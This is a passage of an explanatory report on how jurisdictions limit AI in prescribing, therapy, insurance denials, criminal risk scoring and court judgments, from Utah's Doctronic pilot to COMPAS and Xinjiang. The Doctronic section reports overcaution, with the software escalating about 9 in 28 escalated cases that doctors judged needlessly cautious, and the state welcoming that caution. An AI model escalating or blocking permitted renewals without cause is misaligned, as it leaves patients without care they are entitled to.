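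The amendment slows the trial. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. At that pace, no more than two groups could have reached 250. If the groups are the nine classes on the published drug list, getting all nine to 250 would take nearly three years, even if requests were spread evenly. The sandbox can run for three years at most. Blood pressure drugs could reach 250 much sooner than eye drops.

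### The first five months, per 100 requests

In May, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly as follows.

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The software recommended renewal | 72 |
| The first doctor agreed | about 66 of the 72 |
| The first or the second doctor agreed | about 70 of the 72 |
| The software escalated the case | 28 |
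| The doctor thought escalation was justified | about 19 of the 28 |
| The doctor thought it was overly cautious | about 9 of the 28 |

Doctronic has publicised the 97% agreement rate (70 out of 72), but the first doctor's rate was 91%. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case and usually thought the renewal was fine. No second doctor is reported to have rechecked the renewals that the first had accepted. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it, so the 91% is the better guide to what happens when one doctor checks the software's work.

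Neither figure measures errors directly. In the six or seven disputed renewals, a doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, but no mistake was proven. In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that Doctronic had rated its disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. But the doctors judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a fall or a new diagnosis, the reviewing doctor might not have known there was a reason to object.

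The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. The sample can't have been larger than the 2,317 requests made in the first nine months. The state has begun an independent review.

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the results "very reasonable". That is fair for software that a doctor still checks, but it is harder to say whether the results would justify moving to phase two, because the agreement lists agreement rates among its benchmarks without setting a minimum. A later Utah trial requires Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 renewals and more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short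 of those thresholds, and even its 97% would narrowly miss them.

The September figures raise another doubt, because the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the published results but completed at most about a quarter of all requests over nine months. The gap may arise because the requests include people whose cases the software never assessed, such as those who abandoned the process, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or failed the identity check. If so, the main obstacle for patients may be reaching the medical questions.

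The software's level of caution is partly a commercial decision. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### The board's objection and the state's reply

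The Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's suspension in a letter dated April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members. Accounts that date the letter to March probably confuse it with a board meeting that month, where the AI office's director explained the pilot.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision because it lets a doctor adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients may spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, adds that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without proper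 physician oversight put patients at risk.

Doctronic and the state answer part of this well by pointing out that many renewals don't get that kind of attention now. A covering clinician may look only briefly at each request in a queue from other doctors' patients. Utah also lets pharmacists give an emergency refill, often of 30 days, without getting a prescriber's approval or seeing the full medical record. The state is therefore comparing the software with an ordinary doctor rather than the careful one the board has in mind. The state concedes in its memo that there is little national data on how thoroughly clinicians review renewals, so neither side can show which comparison is fair.

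State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because it was in phase one, with a doctor reviewing every decision. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, made the same point to Axios in *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The doctor's review was a sound reason to think patients were safe in April, but a weak reply to the board, since the pilot is meant to find out whether that review can stop. The officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and suggested that it had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by sending the letter outside a public meeting.

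Relations have improved since. The board now has a working group that gives feedback on new proposals, and state officials asked it to help assess about 40 of them. The state also moved to change Doctronic's terms of service, which had disclaimed all liability for malpractice.

The evidence behind the original approval was thin. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI and the clinician gave the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But urgent-care visits are mostly for new complaints, while the decision to renew a prescription depends on what has changed over months or years of taking the drug.

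### The FDA, and Utah's next trials

Utah can't waive federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. Bressman argues that the software counts as a device, but the FDA had signalled by July that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot therefore depends on the FDA choosing not to act, and that could change under new leadership or after a serious injury.

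Doctronic's first twelve months ended in October 2026, and an extension required a new decision from the state. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients on November 19, which suggests that the state granted the extension. In the summer, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. None of these accounts shows that a prescription renewal has yet reached a Utah pharmacy without a doctor's approval. By its spring update, the state had also found no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

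Utah expanded the programme anyway. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new trials on October 6. One is another refill service. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the other two cover care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne.

In the acne trial, the software will diagnose patients and choose new drugs for them, which Doctronic's agreement did not allow. The company, Nolla Health, will charge from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The safeguards are therefore tighter. The software may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and must turn away or escalate children, pregnant patients and severe cases. At first, two independent doctors must approve each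 prescription. Nolla can apply to have doctors review prescriptions after they are issued once the software has reached 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases and has not missed any condition that should stop a prescription.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is on Utah's list of healthcare AI advisers, had warned in JAMA Health Forum of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a product after it has passed its first review. Each new use in Utah has had its own review and contract, so the state's expansion isn't quite scope creep. But within ten months Utah went from letting AI renew old prescriptions to letting it write new ones, before the first trial had tested what happens without a doctor's approval.

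### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China's national rules for online medical care, issued in 2022, prohibit what Utah is testing. The doctor who sees the patient must personally issue the prescription, AI may not generate it automatically, and software may not impersonate the doctor. In early 2025 the health insurance authority of Hunan province restated the national ban on AI-generated prescriptions, which news reports often mistook for a new policy.

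The rules address a specific abuse. On some pharmacy sites, a customer would choose a drug first, and the site would then produce a prescription to match. The 2022 rules also prohibit supplying a medicine before a doctor has prescribed it. Chinese regulators were thus dealing with sellers who profit from each approval, whereas Utah's officials were thinking mainly of patients who can't get an appointment. (Doctronic charges for its renewals too, though only $4.)

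In May 2026 the national drug regulator addressed the next step, the pharmacist's check of a prescription before sale. Reports differ on how far its guidelines go. Sixth Tone reported an outright ban on using AI for this check, while other reports say only that AI may not replace the pharmacist who does it. The narrower rule would still let software warn a pharmacist that two drugs interact, whereas an outright ban would stop platforms from using it for the review at all.

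China's 2018 national standards for hospitals give some support to the narrower reading. They make the pharmacist chiefly responsible for reviewing prescriptions but allow software to help. Pharmacists must personally review whatever the software flags or can't assess. A regulator that considers such warnings useful in hospitals is unlikely to consider them harmful online, unless it distrusts the platforms more than the software, which is quite possible given the history. Under either reading, a pharmacist must approve the sale, and the 2022 rules still require a doctor to write the prescription.

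### India and Saudi Arabia

India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, issued in March 2020, bar platforms based on AI or machine learning from counselling patients or prescribing medicines to them. Software may assist a registered doctor with evaluation, diagnosis or management, but the doctor must deliver the final prescription or advice directly to the patient. Regulators can blacklist a platform that breaks the rules, after which no doctor may use it for telemedicine.

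The same guidelines let doctors consult patients by video, telephone or, in some cases, text message, and renew many existing prescriptions this way. India has made doctors easier to reach but still leaves the decision to them. This would solve the problem Utah describes only if enough doctors were available.

Requiring direct contact is stricter than requiring a signature. Even in phase one, a Utah doctor can approve a renewal from the software's notes without speaking to the patient. An Indian doctor who did that would not meet the requirement, because they would have reviewed the case without delivering the advice.

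A trial in Saudi Arabia automated more of the visit than Utah's did. In April 2025 the Chinese company Synyi AI opened a clinic in the eastern region of Al-Ahsa with Almoosa Health, a Saudi hospital group. Patients described their symptoms on a tablet to an "AI doctor" called Dr Hua, which asked further questions and analysed data and images that human assistants collected. It then produced a treatment plan, which a doctor reviewed and signed without necessarily meeting the patient. Other doctors were available for emergencies. The system covered about 30 respiratory illnesses.

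Synyi AI reported an error rate below 0.3% in tests before the clinic opened. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counted as an error and how difficult the cases were. Each treatment still needed approval, although the company presented the clinic as one where AI replaced the doctor as the first point of contact. This approval requirement was legally close to Utah's phase one, even though the software decided far more.

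### Therapy: a ban in Illinois, disclosure in Utah

A doctor can stop an AI-written prescription before it reaches the patient, but therapy happens in conversation, so the patient has already received the treatment by the time anyone reads the transcript. Because advance approval is impractical, lawmakers have mostly had to choose between keeping AI out of these conversations and regulating how it behaves in them.

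Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if it records or transcribes the session. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000.

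The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Whether a product is legal therefore depends largely on how the company describes it. A chatbot sold as a therapist is plainly illegal, but a general-purpose chatbot that discusses a user's depression for hours may fall outside the act if its maker never claims to offer therapy. The ban should keep people from mistaking software for a professional, but it probably does less to keep them from relying on it.

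Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots regulates them without banning them. A chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first access, when the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The law bars its maker from selling identifiable health information and limits advertising within the conversation. The state's AI office argues that these standards gave companies a clear path to offer their products in Utah. The state has gone further in its regulatory sandbox, which includes a youth therapy programme that Axios reports is on trial in some schools.

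Disclosure relies on people being able to judge how far to trust software once they know they are talking to it. That is reasonable for somebody who wants help with sleep, but much less so for somebody in a crisis, who may need another person to notice the danger. Utah addresses this more directly in the Legion Health trial, which requires an immediate handover to a clinician if a patient shows signs of suicidal thinking or mania. But Legion's software renews medicines under a contract with the state, which an ordinary chatbot does not have.

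### Who may refuse to pay?

Health insurers in the United States often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. For a patient who can't afford the treatment, a refusal to pay has much the same effect as forbidding it.

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based even partly on medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue can do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. Any AI that insurers use in the process must draw on the patient's own circumstances, not solely on data about groups, and state regulators can inspect these tools.

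The act leaves insurers free to automate approvals. Utah divides decisions the same way, in that software can approve prescriptions and a person handles everything else, but this protects patients better in insurance than in prescribing. A mistaken insurance approval usually costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated. In prescribing, a mistaken approval can injure the patient.

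Other states have followed. Texas bars the firms that review claims from using automated systems to make adverse decisions, even in part, and an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review denials individually. These laws leave a large gap because most Americans with insurance through work are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law shields those plans from most state insurance rules.

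Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has a similar rule. In January 2026 it began a six-state trial in which private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, but a clinician must make any decision to refuse. The companies that must follow this rule earn a share of the money they save Medicare, so they have a financial interest in refusals.

A clinician's involvement can also be minimal. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests. SB 1120 would require a competent professional to make such decisions on the facts of each case, but it sets no minimum review time.

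## May a computed risk score decide who is arrested, detained or released?

Most governments that use risk scores let officials consider them when deciding whether to detain someone, but leave the decision to the officials. American judges may see a score when they set bail or pass sentence, and the prison and probation service in England and Wales completes more than a thousand risk assessments a day. The European Union bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime from their profile alone, and India's Supreme Court has proposed keeping risk scores out of court altogether. But a system's formal role can understate its influence. In China's Xinjiang region, police software only flagged people for investigation, yet in one week of 2017 officials detained about two-thirds of the people it flagged.

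| Jurisdiction | What a score or alert may do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Inform bail, sentencing and parole | State laws and court rulings |
| England and Wales | Inform policing, bail, sentencing and release | General equality and data-protection law |
| European Union | Support a human assessment that doesn't rest on profiling alone | The AI Act |
| India | Nothing in court, if the draft takes effect | A proposed absolute ban |
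| Xinjiang | Serve as grounds for detention in practice | An officer's investigation, on paper |

### From a criminal record to a number

The developers of a risk score start with records of people whom courts released. They look for facts that were more common among those who later missed a hearing or were arrested again. They assign points to each fact according to how closely it is related to that outcome, and a new defendant's score is the sum of their points.

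The formula for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky uses, is public, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points for each factor. For example, police might arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one old misdemeanour conviction and missed a court date last year. On the scale for the risk of a new arrest, the pending charge adds 3 points, the conviction 1 and the missed date 1, for a total of 5 out of 13. A man of 22 with the same record would get 7. The formula then converts the total to a six-point scale, on which the older man's 5 becomes a 4.

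The formula doesn't specify what a court should do with a score of 4. Suppose one county recommends release for scores of 4 or less, while its neighbour recommends detention for scores of 4 or more. If judges follow the recommendations, the man with 5 points will be released in the first county but jailed in the second.

Suppose also that police would rearrest 30 of every 100 people who score 4 if courts released them all. The stricter county jails all 100, which prevents those 30 arrests but also jails 70 people whom police would not have arrested again. The other county releases all 100, and police rearrest 30 of them. Better data could improve the estimate of 30, but it can't settle how many people it is right to jail to prevent one arrest.

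*What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Department of Justice's Bureau of Justice Assistance, acknowledges that there is relatively little empirical guidance on where to set cut-offs. It advises taking local resources into account, because a "high-risk" label doesn't help staff choose whom to supervise if it covers more people than they can manage. This is sensible for allocating supervision, but if a county set cut-offs for detention the same way, whether someone was detained could depend on how many cells were free.

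The outcomes a score predicts are also narrower than they sound. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. A "new criminal arrest" depends on where police patrol as well as on who breaks the law.

### How the PSA reaches a judge

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which runs the PSA, stresses that the assessment itself recommends neither release nor detention. Local officials write a Release Conditions Matrix that turns the scores into a recommendation for the judge. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* describes a grid that matches a person's scores for missed hearings and new arrests to a presumptive level of release, and a table that lists the conditions for each level.

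A grid can greatly change what a score means. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the two scores together put a defendant in one of five risk levels, and a flag for violence raises that level by one. A defendant who scores 4 for missed hearings can fall anywhere from level 2 to level 5, depending on the other score. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to report the PSA's scores separately and never combine them, but a grid like this combines two of them to produce a recommendation.

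The same requirements ban calculating the score by hand, to avoid mistakes, and make every report show the person's result on all nine factors. A defence lawyer can therefore notice a conviction that belongs to somebody else and work out the correct score. The lawyer can also argue that the grid is too harsh, since local officials chose it.

### What Wisconsin allowed in *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis challenged a trial judge's use of COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool made by Northpointe, in sentencing him. He had no access to the formula behind his scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in his case, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), is the best-known American ruling on risk scores at sentencing.

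Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge could still consider the dropped charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its ten-point scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report containing these scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is.

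The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive sentences totaling eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that this denied him due process because he could not check the formula, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret, because the judge had sentenced him on data about a group, and because COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the figure of 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information made the scores wrong. But this only let him correct the inputs, and he had no way of finding out whether the formula gave too much weight to old arrests. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used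 his sex. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it compared him with other men.

The court upheld the sentence but limited what judges may do with COMPAS:

| Judges may use a score to help | Judges may not use a score |
|---|---|
| divert low-risk offenders from prison | to determine whether someone goes to prison |
| assess whether someone can live safely under supervision | as the deciding factor in that assessment |
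| set the conditions of probation or supervision | to determine how severe a sentence is |

The rule in the top row is hard to apply. If a low score can keep one offender out of prison, then the lack of a low score helps to send another one there. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence, but most criminal files contain a factor they can cite. The trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given it little or no weight. Outsiders can't check whether such a statement is true.

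Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about the tool's weaknesses. The warnings cover the secret formula, the reliance on group data, doubts about racial fairness and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin. They also cover the tool's purpose, since Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges decide sentences. These warnings are fair, but a judge can't use them to work out whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

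*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts. The opinion lists states with different rules, including Kentucky, where sentencing judges must consider the results of a risk assessment. Virginia has since passed a law requiring a person to make such decisions. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025) found no dedicated federal law on AI. Federal prisons use a tool called PATTERN to track changes in prisoners' risk and help decide who can earn time credits.

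Some American police forces scored people before any new arrest, but later stopped. Chicago's police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years to predict who would be involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim, so a high score could mean that someone needed protection. The department ended the programme in November 2019, partly because the scores were unreliable. Los Angeles police closed a similar programme after an audit found that almost half of the people labelled "chronic offenders" had at most one arrest for violent crime.

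### England and Wales: advice with a great deal of influence

The UK Parliament has passed no law specifically on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Kingdom* (2025), so police and probation services work under general laws on equality, data protection and police powers. Their main tool for managing offenders is the Offender Assessment System (OASys). Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week, according to January 2025 figures.

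In OASys, an assessor scores factors that can change, such as housing, work, drug use and attitudes. The system adds the person's age, criminal record and other fixed facts, and estimates the likelihood of violent and non-violent reoffending. The results inform decisions on bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to rehabilitation. A simpler tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, uses age, sex and criminal history to predict reoffending within two years.

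Both tools are advisory in law, but the Oxford Institute reports that OASys scores are the "most influential document" in planning and managing a sentence, and that a low score can often lead to release on the papers, without a hearing. As in Kentucky, the score has most influence when it supports leniency. Someone with a high score still gets a hearing, but with the unfavourable score already in the file.

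Durham's police used a score to help decide whom to prosecute. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool used many decision trees and 34 variables, including postcode, to classify arrested people as low, medium or high risk. Those at low or medium risk could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it. The force stopped using the tool in 2021, after a police research charity found that it overestimated reoffending and that its data were discriminatory.

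Avon and Somerset Police have scored people on a much larger scale. The force has said that it gave risk scores to as many as 170,000 people over six years. Some of its tools predicted who would commit offences such as stalking, and others predicted who would become a victim. A score can affect someone's life without leading to an arrest, by changing how much attention they get from officers. Such a score is harder to challenge than a bail ruling because there is no hearing and the person may never learn of it.

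### The EU's ban turns on the word "solely"

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The act's preamble lists nationality, address, number of children, debts and type of car as examples of these characteristics, and says that people should be judged on what they have actually done.

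The ban does not apply when AI helps a person assess whether a suspect took part in a crime, as long as objective, verifiable facts already link the suspect to it. Police could use software to search a fraud suspect's bank records, but not to rank a city's residents by how likely they are to commit fraud.

The act allows systems that use more than profiling to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, but classifies them as high-risk. Whether a system is legal therefore depends on what counts as more than profiling. A score based on previous convictions uses verifiable facts, but those facts concern the person's past rather than a new crime. It is debatable whether an assessment still relies solely on profiling if an officer reads the score, adds a sentence about the suspect's circumstances and signs the form.

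The ban already applies, but the AI Act's duties for permitted high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027. Until then, a police force whose tool narrowly avoids the ban has few duties under the Act, although data-protection law still applies.

The ban covers predictions about people, so it generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen. These forecasts can be very inaccurate. According to the Oxford Institute, fewer than 100 of one program's 23,631 forecasts in 2018 in Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime of the predicted type.

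### India's proposed ban

India's draft prevents any debate about the word "solely". The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) defines risk scoring as using an AI system to give a person a number or category that "purports to estimate" how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as committing an offence, reoffending or failing to appear in court.

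Regulation 20 would prohibit risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including to assess flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility or a witness's credibility. A separate clause would stop courts from using AI to predict the conduct of accused people, witnesses, parties or lawyers, even without a score. Judges in Kentucky treat a computed flight risk as one factor among many, which an Indian judge could not do under these rules.

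Under the draft, a Chief Justice could relax most of the regulations for a particular court or AI system by giving written reasons, but could not relax the prohibitions in Regulation 20, which the draft calls "absolute and non-derogable". The Supreme Court's AI committee would review the regulations periodically, so the judiciary could presumably still amend the prohibitions, but any amendment would apply to all courts.

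The draft also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, so this strictness doesn't come from a general dislike of the technology. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) connects the ban to the American dispute over COMPAS, including defendants' difficulty in examining a private company's method.

The ban covers courts and tribunals but not the police or prisons, which are two possible gaps. In August 2026, the Supreme Court declined to issue guidelines on the use of AI by other parts of government and asked the central government to consider the matter, according to Shrivastava (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*.

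The second gap is the draft's definition of AI, a machine-based system that "infers, learns, and generates" predictions from data. A machine-learning model plainly qualifies. A fixed points formula like the PSA does not learn anything once its developers have set the weights, so a court might conclude that it isn't AI at all. That would be an odd result, because the ban describes almost exactly what the PSA does. (The EU act raises a similar doubt, since its definition also requires a system to infer.)

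The judiciary does not appear to have adopted the draft. The Supreme Court published it on June 3, 2026 and extended the deadline for comments to July 15. The Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran still called the rules a draft on November 24. If adopted, they would take effect in the Supreme Court only on a date that the Chief Justice of India announces, and in each High Court and the courts below it only on a date that the High Court's Chief Justice chooses.

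Judges would still make their own predictions if computed ones were banned. An Indian judge who hears a bail application, for example, has to consider whether the accused might flee. Keeping scores out of court also does not guarantee that fewer people are jailed. About three-quarters of India's prisoners were awaiting trial at the end of 2022, according to the National Crime Records Bureau.

### Xinjiang: when an alert is enough

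The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. *China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) examined the code of a mobile app that officials used with the platform. The platform collected data from sources such as checkpoints, phones and home visits, and sent officials the names of people to investigate. People could come under suspicion for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or socialising little with neighbours. Many of the rules seemed to be simple conditions, not estimates of probability, so the platform was technically cruder than many risk scores.

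Formally, an alert started an investigation and an official decided what to do next. Leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in *China Cables* (2019) record that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention. China's government called the documents fabricated and said the camps were vocational training centres.

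Another bulletin in the leak instructed officers to investigate, one by one, people who had used a particular file-sharing app, and to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training".

An officer reviewed each case, just as a judge reviews a PSA score, but this instruction made detention the default when the officer remained unsure. The people flagged had no independent court where they could dispute the alert. An American defendant can at least argue before a judge that the score is wrong, and the law presumes the defendant innocent. Both systems were compatible with a rule that "a human makes the final decision", so we can infer little from such a rule about how much power an alert has.

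### Do scores make decisions more consistent and reduce detention?

Judges predict behaviour whether or not they have a score. The Wisconsin court worried about officials deciding on intuition or standard practice, without any tested facts. The PSA gives two defendants with the same record the same score, even if one appears before a stern judge and the other before a lenient one, or they appear before the same judge on a good day and a bad one.

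That is a real gain, but more for the score than for the decision, because counties write different grids and judges can depart from the recommendation.

A risk score can be consistent and still predict poorly. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA on people whom a South Dakota county had released without requiring money bail. The score for missed hearings did not separate people at higher risk from those at lower risk. The score for new arrests did better, with "fair" validity. A judge in that county who relied on the missed-hearing score would have treated people differently for no good reason.

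COMPAS also has a mixed record. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study for the same system judged it reliable. In the 2010 study, the scale for general reoffending reached 0.70 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that a randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scale for violence, which matters most for a decision to detain, was below 0.70.

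The claim that scores reduce detention is harder to test. APPR's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* reports that the PSA has helped places release more people and rely less on money bail "when used with other pretrial improvements". Those other improvements make it hard to tell how much the score contributed. New Jersey, for instance, held far fewer people before trial after it adopted the PSA in 2017, but it almost eliminated money bail at the same time.

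Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found more discouraging results in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider risk assessments when setting bail. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. Kentucky later avoided that problem by releasing some people based directly on their scores, without a judge. If the aim is to jail fewer people, a rule that releases people with low scores is likely to do more than advice that a judge can ignore.

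### Bias, secrecy and judging a person by a group

The best-known evidence of racial bias is a study of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. According to the Wisconsin court's summary, black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

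Both sides could be right. The invented figures below show how.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested | 50 | 30 |
| Rated high-risk | 75 | 25 |
| Rearrested among those rated high-risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Rated high-risk among those not rearrested | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A high-risk rating means a 60% chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people who would not have been rearrested, those in group A are about four times as likely to get that rating as those in the other group. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved that an imperfect score can't avoid this conflict when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Northpointe's measure, whether a rating means the same thing in both groups, matters to a judge interpreting a score, but a defendant who would not have been rearrested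 has more reason to care about the chance of being wrongly rated high-risk. If police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, the patrols account for part of the difference in rearrest rates, so even the matching 60% figures would hide some unfairness.

A tool can also be less accurate for one group than for another. In Pennington County, both PSA scores predicted outcomes better for white people than for Native Americans. The prison and probation service in England and Wales found in 2015 that OASys predicted less accurately for black and mixed-ethnicity offenders than for white ones, and as of September 2025 it had published no official review since. This problem is easier to fix than the mathematical conflict, because an agency can test a score on its own population and stop using it where it fails. Neither finding shows that judges would be fairer without a score, because judges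 may have biases that nobody has measured. Courts also don't learn whether the people they detained would have returned for trial.

Secrecy is a strong objection to COMPAS but not to risk scores in general. The PSA's formula, for example, is public, so a defendant can check the calculation. A separate clause in India's draft bars opaque AI from court processes that affect a person's rights or liberty. The draft's ban on risk scoring would therefore make a difference mainly for transparent tools, so it needs a justification other than secrecy.

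The most likely justification is that a score judges a person by what other people did. Northpointe's guide says that risk assessment is "not about prediction at the individual level". According to Wisconsin's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases.

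Human predictions share this weakness. A judge who thinks that unemployed young men tend to miss court is also generalising from a group, probably a smaller and less carefully recorded one. But a judge can hear that a man missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, while the PSA counts the missed hearing and has no input for the reason. A score is therefore more defensible when someone with time and authority can listen to the explanation.

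The choice of inputs also affects how fair the comparison is. The PSA's nine factors leave out race, ethnicity, geography and sex. Durham's tool used postcode, and COMPAS takes sex into account. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often on average, so a tool that ignored it would misclassify both men and women. But accuracy alone can't settle which facts a court may hold against someone, because the same reasoning could justify using almost any trait that improved a prediction, including race, which the law would not tolerate.

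The objection is strongest when a court decides how long a sentence should be. A sentence is partly meant to punish what the offender did, and other people's later crimes have no bearing on that. Bail decisions mainly concern the future, so a prediction is more relevant, but a defendant jailed because of it is still legally innocent.

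## May AI write or decide a criminal judgment?

No country appears to let an AI system convict or sentence anyone without a judge. But courts are using software for more of the work that leads to a judgment, including checking evidence, finding the relevant law, proposing a sentence and writing a first draft. China has gone furthest. England is planning a more modest pilot, and some American judges already get draft rulings from AI. All of these systems formally leave the decision to a judge, but how much thought the judge gives it can vary widely.

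### The robot judge that Estonia never built

In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked for a "robot judge" to decide small claims. Others repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). The ministry was still getting questions about it three years later. Its *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the Wired article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project or even the ambition for one. The system Wired described would have decided only civil disputes, and a human judge could have revised the results.

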